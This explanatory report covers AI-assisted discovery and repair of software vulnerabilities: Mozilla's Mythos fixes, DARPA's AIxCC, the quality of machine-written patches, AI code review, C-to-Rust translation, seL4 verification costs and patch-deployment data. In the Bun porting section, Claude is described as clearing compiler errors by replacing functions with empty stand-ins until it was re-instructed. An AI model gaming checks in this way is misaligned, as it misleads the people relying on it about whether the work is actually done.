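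Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the second. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a short code computed from the details. Once it reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code to check that the details haven't changed. This makes it hard to rewrite a finding afterwards, but nobody can use the code to confirm that a finding is a real flaw while its details are still secret.

In September, Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compared the ledger with the dashboard. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. If the ledger was right, maintainers had fixed about one flaw a day over the summer instead of three. However, Anthropic may have been slow to update the ledger.

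He also found that maintainers rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The outside firms agree with Claude much more often, giving the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but they may be inclined to play down its flaws. Either way, a maintainer who considers a flaw minor has less reason to fix it quickly, which could help explain the slow patching.

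### Organisations that fix their own code

Mozilla has paid engineers and decides when to release its software. In April it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from the earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, counting flaws from all sources, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In 2025 it fixed 20 to 30 a month. The April figure is 14 a day, more than four times the rate for all 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard. But April was a peak, and the average over February, March and April was about six a day. Mozilla doesn't say how many flaws it had found but not yet fixed, so its remediation coverage is unknown.

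This took software and many people as well as the model. Mozilla built software around the model that writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, so engineers received reproducible crashes rather than claims to investigate. It then connected this software to its existing process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping fixes. Over 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions long days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, warned other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else".

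Here is a rough estimate of the labour per fix:

- 423 fixes in April (measured by Mozilla)
- 100 people (Mozilla says that over 100 contributed code)
- 160 hours of work per person (assumed)

That gives about 38 hours per fix. The contributors probably did other work too. If they spent only a tenth of their time on this, the figure drops to about four hours. The estimate excludes work done before April.

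Other companies have also fixed flaws quickly. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says this is faster than in open source mainly because a company can change its own code at once, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who hear about the flaw from someone else. The comparison with open source is rough, because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many companies fixed them.

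### What a machine-written fix costs

The US defence research agency DARPA tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in open-source code, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43 (61% of the 70), taking 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

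The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C. According to DARPA's results page, the teams had done about equally well in the two languages, so their success on the planted C flaws was a poor guide to how they would do on real ones. Six is a small sample, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* notes that maintainers had independently found and patched one of them. Still, *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes a similar gap between what the techniques can do and how well they work in practice.

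The organisers' figure of about $152 is the average cost of a successful task of any kind, such as proving that a flaw exists or assessing a bug report, not the cost of a fix. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). This overstates the cost of patching alone, because it includes the cost of finding the flaws and counts a flaw once even if several teams patched it.

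Repair costs much less when someone has already found the flaw. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, gave several AI systems 178 known flaws to fix. OpenAI's Codex used $0.86 of model time per flaw, and their own system, Kumushi, used $4.02. Including failed attempts, each fix that human experts judged sound cost about $1.30 with Codex and $5.50 with Kumushi.

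### Why a "plausible patch" may not be a fix

Benchmarks for automatic repair usually report the share of flaws for which a system produces a plausible patch. A patch is plausible if the patched program passes the available tests, which typically include the input that first triggered the flaw and the project's own test suite. Sistany notes that recent systems score above 80% on such benchmarks.

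A patch can pass the tests without removing the flaw. Suppose a program crashes when it opens an image file whose stated width is larger than its actual width. One patch makes the crashing function stop early. Another rejects the false width when the program loads the file. Both prevent the crash, but after the first patch, any other function that relies on the stated width can still fail.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their definition of plausible was stricter than most, because the patch also had to survive 12 hours of automatically generated variations on the original input. Three raters with experience in security research then examined each plausible patch without knowing which system had written it.

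| Out of 178 flaws | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible patch | 153 (86%) | 152 (85%) |
| Patch also fixes the root cause | 119 (67%) | 129 (72%) |
| Patch also contains no unrelated changes | 92 (52%) | 91 (51%) |

So only about half of the flaws received a patch that fixed the underlying problem and did nothing else. Human programmers often fix symptoms too, as Wang and colleagues point out, so these systems may not be much worse than people. To check this, raters would have to judge human patches in the same way. The experiment used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

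Benchmark rates also depend on how much information the system is given. Sistany objects that benchmark flaws come with a reproducible trigger and good tests, which makes them the easiest to repair. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested Codex with three models on two groups of flaws. Codex fixed 75–90% of the flaws that came with a report pinpointing the crash, but only 42–65% of a group where it had to work out more of the attack itself.

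But the same study suggests that the objection is getting weaker, because systems can now score well without a trigger. On another benchmark, of 230 flaws, the systems received only the code and a written description of each flaw, and their fixes had to pass hidden tests. Shi and colleagues' own system fixed 73–89% of the flaws, depending on the model.

Even so, an 80% rate on that benchmark doesn't mean that AI could clear 80% of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard. People had already confirmed and fixed every flaw on the benchmark, so each was known to be fixable. The dashboard's candidates include false alarms, duplicates and problems that nobody has yet designed a fix for.

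### Is writing the patch the slow part?

Sistany argues that writing patches isn't most of the work of fixing software flaws. Someone also has to work out what else a change might break, adapt it to older versions still in use, schedule a release and get customers to upgrade. AI that writes code faster doesn't remove these jobs. He concedes that he knows of no published breakdown of the costs, and that his claim fails if writing patches turns out to be most of the work.

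The costs above support him, since a few dollars of model time can often produce a decent patch for a known flaw. Waiting for the next scheduled release can easily take longer than writing the patch. If a vendor releases fixes every three months, a finished patch waits about six weeks on average. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly releases, which would cut that wait to about two weeks.

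The best evidence against Sistany's view comes from maintainers. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need more time to design patches, which is close to writing them, the step Sistany says isn't the problem. He also accepts that some flaws are hard to fix because the repair means changing a program's structure, and that automatic repair is furthest from handling these. If AI clears the easy flaws first, the hard ones will make up more of the queue, and writing patches could become the slow part.

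Some of this disagreement is about what "writing" a patch includes. Designing a patch means deciding how the program should behave and making sure that nothing else depends on the old behaviour, and Sistany's own list includes much of that work. The practical question is how much time a maintainer saves when a report comes with a finished patch.

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a person needs 16 minutes to review a machine-written patch. At that speed, reviewing one patch for each of the 4,458 unpatched reports would take about 1,200 hours, or less than two hours per project. At the 4 to 38 hours per fix estimated for Firefox, fixing them would take roughly 10 to 90 person-years. The 1,200-hour total holds only if every patch is good, and it excludes testing and release, while the Firefox figure includes writing the fix. Anthropic could test directly whether machine-written patches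 speed up fixes by attaching them to a random half of its reports and comparing how soon maintainers fix the flaws in each half.

Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step, and they do limit how many reports it sends. But maintainers already receive more than six times as many reports as they fix, so faster triage would mostly lengthen their queues. It would help more if the reports went to projects that hadn't received any yet.

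### Who reviews the patches?

If AI writes most patches, the people who approve changes have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

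By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

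He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Programmers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is only mildly encouraging for automating the review of security patches, because programmers undo a change when they notice that something has broken, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues also caution that their measures miss some defects.

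A volunteer project may also be less willing than a company to let AI approve its code. And the company was an unusually favourable case because it had many new code repositories and didn't limit spending on AI tools. In repositories created since 2022, developers completed about 44% more pull requests after they started using AI. In older repositories the increase was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the code that needs hardening is old, like the browser code in which Mozilla found flaws that were 15 and 20 years old.

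A single change that blocks many flaws at once can reduce the number of patches that need review. In recent years, researchers had found several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page's code from the rest of the computer, by tampering with shared objects called prototypes. Mozilla stopped fixing these one at a time and made the prototypes unchangeable by default. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI scans, they found many failed attempts to escape this way.

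## What would it take to rewrite or prove the code instead?

Translating a program into a safer language has become cheap. In two large trials reported in 2026, AI systems did it for 2 to 31 cents of model time per line. Much of the remaining work is showing that the new program behaves like the old one and getting people to switch to it. Proving code correct would rule out more flaws than translating it. But seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof, has only about 10,500 lines, and each cost hundreds of dollars.

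### What each method rules out

Because a memory-safe language blocks even undiscovered memory flaws, it no longer matters how many of them are left.

In the 2026 keynote *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach describes a short C program that checks a password. The program sets aside room for eight characters and keeps a flag in nearby memory that records whether the password was right. It never checks the length of the input, so a long password overwrites the flag, and the program lets in someone who doesn't know the password. Safe Rust would stop the input from overwriting the flag.

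According to Wallach, rewriting all C and C++ in safe Rust would eliminate these overflows, as well as flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released or mistakes one type of data for another. Roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory errors. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) reports that memory flaws fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, while Google was moving sensitive code to Rust. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, the number of memory flaws fell by about 90%.

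The other 30% remain. For example, a Rust program can still pass a stranger's text to a database as a command. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which let attackers into systems around the world, was in a library written in Java, a memory-safe language. Rust programs can also stop abruptly when something unexpected happens. Stopping is safer than corrupting memory, but Wallach attributes a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to such a stop.

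Rust also lets programmers take over responsibility for memory safety from the compiler inside blocks of code marked "unsafe". Programs need such blocks to call C libraries or control hardware directly.

Formal verification covers logic errors as well. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its code meets its specification and protects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The definitions of those three properties are short enough for people to check by reading. The proof doesn't cover faulty hardware, devices that can write to memory without going through the kernel, or programs that run on the kernel.

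Some new processors catch many memory errors without any rewriting. Recent Apple chips tag each piece of memory and halt a program that writes across a boundary between tags. Wallach points out that this doesn't help the computers people already own.

### The Great Refactor

In August 2025 IFP proposed a nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. The proposed budget is about $100 million, and roughly 70% of it would pay for expert staff. IFP expects to need tens of people.

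The nonprofit would choose libraries by their popularity, security importance, state of maintenance and difficulty of translation. Ideally, a lot of software would depend on the library, few people would maintain it, and it would have enough tests to check a translation. Such libraries may be hard to find, because old code often lacks good tests, as Wallach notes, and a library with few maintainers probably does too.

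IFP suggests starting with network protocols, system utilities and parsers, which turn incoming files and messages into data a program can use. Wallach says hand-written parsers are "arguably" the source of 80% of published flaws in C and C++ code. If that is roughly right, rewriting the parsers alone could bring most of the benefit while replacing only a fraction of the 100 million lines.

Each translation would go through several checks. It would have to pass the library's tests, then fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs. Other software would compare its behaviour with the original's. Finally, security and Rust experts would review the code with help from AI. They could not read all of it closely:

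- 100 million lines (IFP's target)
- 200 lines reviewed per hour (assumed)
- 1,800 working hours in a year (assumed)

That comes to about 280 person-years. Fifty people working for five years would supply 250, and they would have other work to do, so the reviewers would have to sample the code or leave most of the review to AI.

IFP expects to save about $2 billion, assuming that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, fixing a flaw costs $3,000 and 70% of flaws involve memory. One way to combine these figures is to say that each memory flaw avoided saves

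0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000

For the project to save $2 billion, the 100 million lines would then have to contain about 74,000 memory flaws. Anthropic's May scan suggests there are far fewer severe ones. If the scanned projects averaged 100,000 lines, 100 million lines would contain about 3,900 severe flaws. If 70% of those are memory flaws, the share IFP uses, avoiding them would save about $74 million, which is less than the project costs.

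That figure is probably too low. It leaves out flaws that the model missed or rated as minor, and one flaw in a popular library can cause many incidents. IFP estimates that attacks and flaws such as WannaCry and Heartbleed each caused billions of dollars in damage, so preventing one event of that size would pay for the whole project. I find this a better argument for the proposal than the $2 billion estimate.

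The proposal also lists its limits. Attackers would turn to other kinds of flaw and to tricking people. Tests might not be enough to show that a translation is faithful, maintainers might not know Rust, and organisations might be slow to install the new versions.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

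To rewrite Bun from Zig to Rust, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude wrote down the rules (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and none of it worked at first. Later, with the code divided into about a hundred parts, the compiler reported some 16,000 errors. Claude removed some of them by replacing functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner changed its instructions. The copies of Claude then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On the eleventh day every test passed on all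 six platforms, and Sumner merged the code.

Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Several things made Bun an easy case. Its tests make over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they could run on the new version whatever language it was in. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, kept its structure in the new one, and had the authority to merge the result. A neglected C library may have none of these advantages.

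The port reduced Bun's memory problems but didn't make it fully memory-safe. In one test, building a small project 2,000 times used 6.7 gigabytes of memory with the old version and 0.6 with the new one. But Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report from a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could eventually be removed and about 4,000 would have to stay. It also found functions labelled safe that were not. In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of "unsafe". Bun also still relies on several large C and C++ libraries.

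For comparison, Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt announced a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" in December 2025, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft to Replace All C/C++ Code With Rust by 2030*. Hunt soon clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows with AI, as Techzine's *Microsoft engineer says Windows isn’t being rewritten to Rust with AI* reported.

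Up to the merge, Sumner's pace was nearly 1.5 million lines a month, which exceeds Hunt's target. Measured up to the first stable release, which Willison dates to 20 August, the pace was about 150,000 lines a month, and a whole team was involved by then. The release also contained many new features, so the port alone may have been ready earlier.

### Translating C automatically

Most of the code that IFP wants to replace is in C or C++. In June 2025 DARPA started TRACTOR, a programme managed by Wallach, to automate the translation of C into Rust. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer. Six teams are taking part, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates their work.

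Older tools already translate C to Rust automatically, but they produce only unsafe Rust, as Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* notes. This code compiles but gains little protection, and it is hard to read. Wallach shows a tool turning a three-line greeting program into more than thirty lines.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports results from IDEAS, the Intel team's code translation tool. IDEAS gives an AI model one function or data structure at a time, starting with those the rest of the program depends on. It sets the compiler to reject any unsafe code in the translation and lets the model try again when the code doesn't compile.

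They used it on a command-line version of Git, the version-control program, with about 112,000 lines of C. They withheld the tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. Translating about 4,600 pieces at roughly 55 cents each cost around $2,500. The translated code compiled without any unsafe code, but only some of it worked. The help command ran correctly, while the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. In one place, the translation checked whether two items had the same memory address instead of the same contents. The model had also left several file functions as empty stand-ins.

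Repairs took another $6.50 of model time and eight hours of human work. Afterwards the program completed a benchmark without crashing, and the command that had crashed gave exactly the right output on a large test case. This is cheap, but the two tests check only part of what the program does.

IDEAS did better on 80 smaller projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, for which it had expert-written tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 translations passed all their tests on the first attempt, and 75 did when the model could see test results as it worked. With GPT-5.4, the counts were 63 and 70. Newer models would probably do better. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory chose these projects to exercise particular memory problems, so the pass rates may not carry over to ordinary software.

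### Testing whether the new code does the same job

The usual way to test a translation is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. This is harder for C than it was for Bun, because C has no standard testing framework and a C program's tests may not run on its Rust version.

IDEAS avoids part of this by replacing the program piece by piece. It puts a wrapper around each new Rust function so that the remaining C code can call it, then tests the hybrid program. If a test fails, the tool translates that piece again. It also converts data from the C format to the Rust format and back to check that no data is lost.

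AI can write missing tests too. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests reached 88% of the possible outcomes of a library's yes-or-no decisions, a measure called branch coverage. The median cost was $4.20 per library. IDEAS produced translations that were no worse with these tests than with the experts' tests. However, none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius don't yet know how to do this for programs with millions of lines.

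Even full branch coverage would not prove that two programs behave the same way. In Wallach's example, a test with a short password reaches the faulty line without triggering the flaw. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, makes a related objection to the Bun port in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to validate a million lines of unreviewed new code.

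Sumner says he read a lot of the code, and copies of Claude reviewed all of it, so "nobody" is an exaggeration. Rust's compiler also catches many of the memory errors that Bun's tests had missed. But the objection holds for errors of logic. By July, Bun's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. One came from a check that also carried out a necessary step. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent drops them from the version that users get, so the step was lost too. At the same rate, translating 100 million lines would introduce about 3,500 faults that someone notices, plus an unknown number of unnoticed ones.

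It can also be hard to decide what "the same" means, because often the only complete description of what an old program should do is its code, flaws included. A faithful translation of the password program would still let in anyone who typed a long enough password. Google's Gemini removed that flaw when it translated the program, as anyone would want. But in a larger program, some users may rely on behaviour that looks like a mistake, so someone has to decide which oddities to keep.

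### What a line costs

The published estimates differ enormously, partly because they cover different work.

| Work | Dollars per line | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the Git program | 0.02 | Model costs measured by Arvinte and Cornelius; excludes repairs |
| Porting Bun | 0.31 | Model use at list prices, from Sumner; excludes staff |
| The Great Refactor | 1 | IFP's budget divided by its target |
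| Building and verifying seL4 | 350–400 | Approximate cost of the finished kernel |
| Rewriting old software | 1,000 | Industry estimate of $1 trillion per billion lines, quoted by Wallach |

Wallach doesn't name the source of the highest figure or say what it includes. It looks high next to Sumner's guess about rewriting Bun by hand, which comes to about $1.70 per line if three engineers cost an assumed $300,000 each for a year. The industry estimate may include testing and certification, or it may be wrong.

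At Bun's rate, model use for the Great Refactor would cost $31 million, about the same as IFP's entire allowance for services and administration. At the rate for the Git program, it would cost a little over $2 million. The budget could therefore cover the translation, but the review estimate above suggests it might not pay for enough people to check the results.

### From seL4 to all the world's software

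One calculation on an online forum applies seL4's cost of $400 per line to larger bodies of code:

- Linux kernel: 40 million lines × $400 = $16 billion
- Core of a Linux system: 250 million lines × $400 = $100 billion
- All software: 500 billion lines × $400 = $200 trillion

Only the first line count was measured. All three results also rely on the assumption that cost grows in proportion to size, so they could be far too low or high.

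These estimates could be too low because large programs cost more per line to verify. A proof about one part has to account for the other parts that can affect it, and a larger program has more of them. The Linux kernel is about 3,800 times the size of seL4. If cost grew with size to the power of 1.2 (an invented figure), verifying Linux would cost about $80 billion, and with a power of 1.5 it would cost about $1 trillion. Linux also has to work with a huge range of hardware, much of it faulty or poorly documented, and nobody has written a full specification of what the kernel should do.

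These estimates could be too high because nobody needs to verify everything. For example, any one machine uses few of Linux's drivers. Instead of proving Linux correct, engineers could add the missing parts to seL4, such as networking, encryption and a few common drivers. Assuming that took 100,000 lines, it would cost $40 million at seL4's rate. The result could not replace Linux on a laptop, but it might be enough for a simple device such as a pump controller. The $200 trillion estimate would fall even more, to $40 billion (0.02% of the total), if engineers verified only 100 million lines of critical code at $400 a line.

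### Can AI write the proofs?

The seL4 figures are for human labour, but AI might do much of that work. Proofs suit AI better than most programming does, because a computer can check every step. People don't have to read a proof or trust the model that wrote it, but they still have to check the specification.

AI models have already solved some of Paul Erdős's open math problems, which suggests they could handle difficult proofs about software. But an Erdős problem is usually short and precise, whereas much of the work in verifying a kernel is deciding what to prove. seL4's developers also designed it for verification, while most old code isn't cleanly separated into parts, which makes proofs harder. If AI nevertheless cut the cost of verification from $400 to $4 a line, 100 million lines would cost $400 million.

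A more modest aim is to prove that a translation matches the original. The old program then serves as the specification, so the translation keeps its logic errors. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* describes a TRACTOR team that has $5 million to combine AI translation with such proofs. Alvin Cheung, one of the team's leaders, called extending the method to C and Rust "a complex and unsolved problem" when the project began.

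Other researchers also expect the work to take years. *Automating C to Rust Translation* (2026) announces a three-year PhD project, with funding from the software company Canonical, to make automatic translation more rigorous. The project aims to handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. That is about the size of Bun, but the project starts from C and aims for safe, maintainable code that behaves correctly.

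### Why users might keep the old version

Wallach says TRACTOR will ultimately have to convince teams to abandon their old C code, which he calls a high bar. A C library's maintainers may not know Rust, and they would have to take responsibility for code they didn't write. If they refuse, someone else has to maintain the translation separately and copy over every later improvement to the original.

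Programs that use the library also have to keep working. Arvinte and Cornelius found that existing C programs usually can't call safe Rust versions directly. The wrappers that solve this often contain unsafe code, and they have to stay until those programs move to Rust.

Some equipment can't run the new version at all. Some small devices have no Rust compiler or can't use Rust's standard library. Code that controls hardware directly can't be written entirely in safe Rust. In regulated industries, the programming tools also need approval. Wallach notes that vendors already offer Rust tools qualified for cars, while those for aircraft, railways and spacecraft are still being prepared.

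IFP would try to win over maintainers by involving them early and giving them AI tools to help with the move. It would lobby Linux distributors to adopt the new libraries, and it wants the US government to favour memory-safe software when it buys software. It also proposes judging the project partly by how many people adopt the translations, which is a more useful measure than the number of lines translated.

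Bun had much less trouble, because its owner controls the program and users get the new version through an ordinary update. Anthropic's own Claude Code started using the Rust version in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Another early user, Prisma, was happy with how it ran but cautioned that the unsafe parts still needed auditing and the translated code still needed review.

Low adoption would greatly reduce the benefit of a rewrite. If memory errors account for 70% of a library's flaws and 30% of its users switch (assumed), the rewrite removes about 21% of users' total exposure to the library's flaws. The 70% of users who don't switch still need patches for the old version.

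## How many devices run unpatched software, and how fast do updates reach them?

In 2025, scans of organisations' computers found 527.3 million instances of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, counting each flaw on each machine as one instance. Four weeks after a US agency listed each flaw as exploited, 35% of the instances were still unfixed, and about 47 million seem likely to stay that way for the foreseeable future.

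These scans mostly leave out home computers, phones, routers and connected household devices. Hundreds of millions of those may no longer get updates, but that is a guess based on assumed figures.

### From upstream patch to installed patch

A patch usually passes through several groups before it reaches a device. When a project's maintainers fix a library that unpacks compressed files, for example, Linux distributors have to build a new package from the fixed code, and companies that include the library in their products have to update their copies and release new versions. Each organisation that runs one of these products then has to notice the update, test it, wait until the system can be offline, install it and often restart the machine. Without a restart, the old code may keep running in memory even though the new files are on the disk.

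Most of the delay in patching a machine is waiting, and the work itself might take a few hours. If packaging takes 3 days, testing takes 7 and a company installs updates once a month (all invented figures), the average machine gets the patch after about 25 days. A machine that misses the monthly slot gets it a month later.

The Log4j flaw of 2021 was hard to clear up partly because so many products included the library. One organisation could have a dozen copies, each from a different supplier, and might not know about any of them.

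Updates often go through more steps to reach embedded devices, which are computers built into products such as routers, cameras and thermostats. The company that makes a router's main chip typically supplies basic software for it, and may have to update that software first. The router's manufacturer then adapts the update to each model, and the owner or internet provider installs it. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to adapt updates for models that are no longer on sale, so many devices get no updates at all. Android updates pass through a similar chain, from Google to the chip maker to the phone maker.

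Delays become more dangerous once a patch is public, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

### Devices past the end of support

Vendors eventually stop making patches for old products. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Here is a rough estimate of how many computers still run it:

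- 1 to 1.5 billion computers running Windows (assumed)
- 20% to 40% of them still on Windows 10 (assumed)

That gives 200 million to 600 million. Some of these still get patches through Microsoft's extended updates, so the number without any is smaller.

Every way of getting a better estimate has a bias. Vendors can see how many devices contact their update servers, but they tend to publish only round figures. Companies that measure web traffic can estimate each operating system's share of page views, but this measure overweights computers that people browse with a lot and misses routers. Internet scans find only devices that are reachable from the internet, and sales figures include devices that people have since thrown away.

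Even without a count, it's possible to work out how the unsupported share depends on the length of support. If sales are steady and every device gets the same treatment,

unsupported share = (years in use − years of support) / years in use

For example, if people use a router for eight years and its manufacturer supports it for the first five, 3/8 of the routers in use (37.5%) are unsupported.

Suppose all manufacturers promised to support every new router for as long as anyone used it. This would make no difference for the first five years, because manufacturers would have supported the new routers that long anyway, and older ones would keep losing support on schedule. The unsupported share would begin to fall in the sixth year and reach zero in the eighth. Lowering it within three years therefore requires getting manufacturers to patch old models again, or replacing the devices.

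According to Sistany, the patching requirements in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act apply to manufacturers from 11 December 2027. The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. But a manufacturer that finds a flaw itself and decides not to fix it does not have to report it under these rules until someone exploits it.

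### How to measure remediation coverage

Remediation coverage (vulnerabilities fixed divided by vulnerabilities identified) measured the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had fixed. It can also measure the share of known flaws that people who run the software have removed from their own machines.

Under Sistany's proposed counting rules, a flaw counts as identified only after someone has confirmed it and removed duplicates. Otherwise, a company with five overlapping scanners would look worse than a company with one good scanner. A flaw counts as fixed only when it is gone. Blocking outside access to a flawed program is a mitigation, so the flaw still counts as identified but not as fixed.

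A company can raise its coverage, the share of identified flaws it has fixed, without fixing any more flaws. Suppose it identifies 500 flaws and fixes 300, for a coverage of 60%. If it then stops scanning a group of old machines that have 150 of the 200 unfixed flaws, its coverage rises to 300/350, or 86%, but its machines are exactly as vulnerable as before. Coverage can also drop when a company buys a better scanner that finds more of the existing flaws.

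Sistany proposes publishing the ratio with a description of what the organisation scanned and how. An organisation could still shrink its scan, but readers could see that it had done so.

### Flaws that attackers already use

CISA keeps a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws that attackers are already using. Because KEVs are few and obviously urgent, one would expect organisations to be better at patching them than at patching other flaws.

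Verizon's annual data breach report includes figures on how quickly organisations patch known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, across more than 13,000 organisations, the share of KEVs fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% in a year. CPO Magazine adds that organisations had partly fixed another 58%, and Sistany gives the share left untouched.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
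|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Partly fixed | 50% (the remainder) | 58% |
| Untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

"Fully fixed" presumably means that an organisation removed the flaw from every affected machine. An organisation that patched 999 of 1,000 machines would then count as having partly fixed the flaw. The 26% figure therefore makes the situation sound worse than it is, although an attacker may need only the one unpatched machine.

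Verizon blames the decline on a sharp increase in the number of flaws, including KEVs. AI is probably not the main cause of that increase, because the report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. The figures are best read as a baseline for how organisations coped before AI increased the number of flaws they had to fix.

Unpatched flaws have also become more important to attackers. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen credentials for the first time.

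### How the backlog grew while the median stayed at nine days

Qualys, whose software scans its customers' machines for known flaws, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the Qualys data in more detail. It counts individual instances, but it doesn't independently confirm Verizon's results, since Verizon used the same data.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
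|---|---|---|---|
| KEV instances | 68.7 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 31 million (45%) | 80 million (27%) | 184 million (35%) |
| Closed by then | 38 million | 216 million | 343 million |

The 45%, the 80 million and the bottom row are calculated from Abbasi's other figures. Organisations closed 59% more instances within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024, but the total number of instances rose by 78%, so the share closed within four weeks fell.

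Over the same period, the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. The median covers only the instances that organisations closed, so it can stay the same while the backlog grows. Suppose a team has 100 flaws to fix one year and closes 80 of them, with a median of nine days. The next year it has 200 and closes 120, again with a median of nine days. The share it closed has fallen from 80% to 60%, and the number of open flaws has risen from 20 to 80.

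Verizon's median of 43 days is probably so much longer because it measures how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on every affected machine, which depends on the slowest one.

The same difference in units would explain how organisations could fully fix only 26% of KEVs yet eventually close most instances. According to Abbasi, 9% of instances have no prospect of closure in the near term. If each affected machine had an independent 91% chance of getting the patch, an organisation with 14 such machines would have only a 27% chance of patching them all (0.91¹⁴). The chances aren't actually independent, because unpatched machines probably cluster in badly run organisations and old systems.

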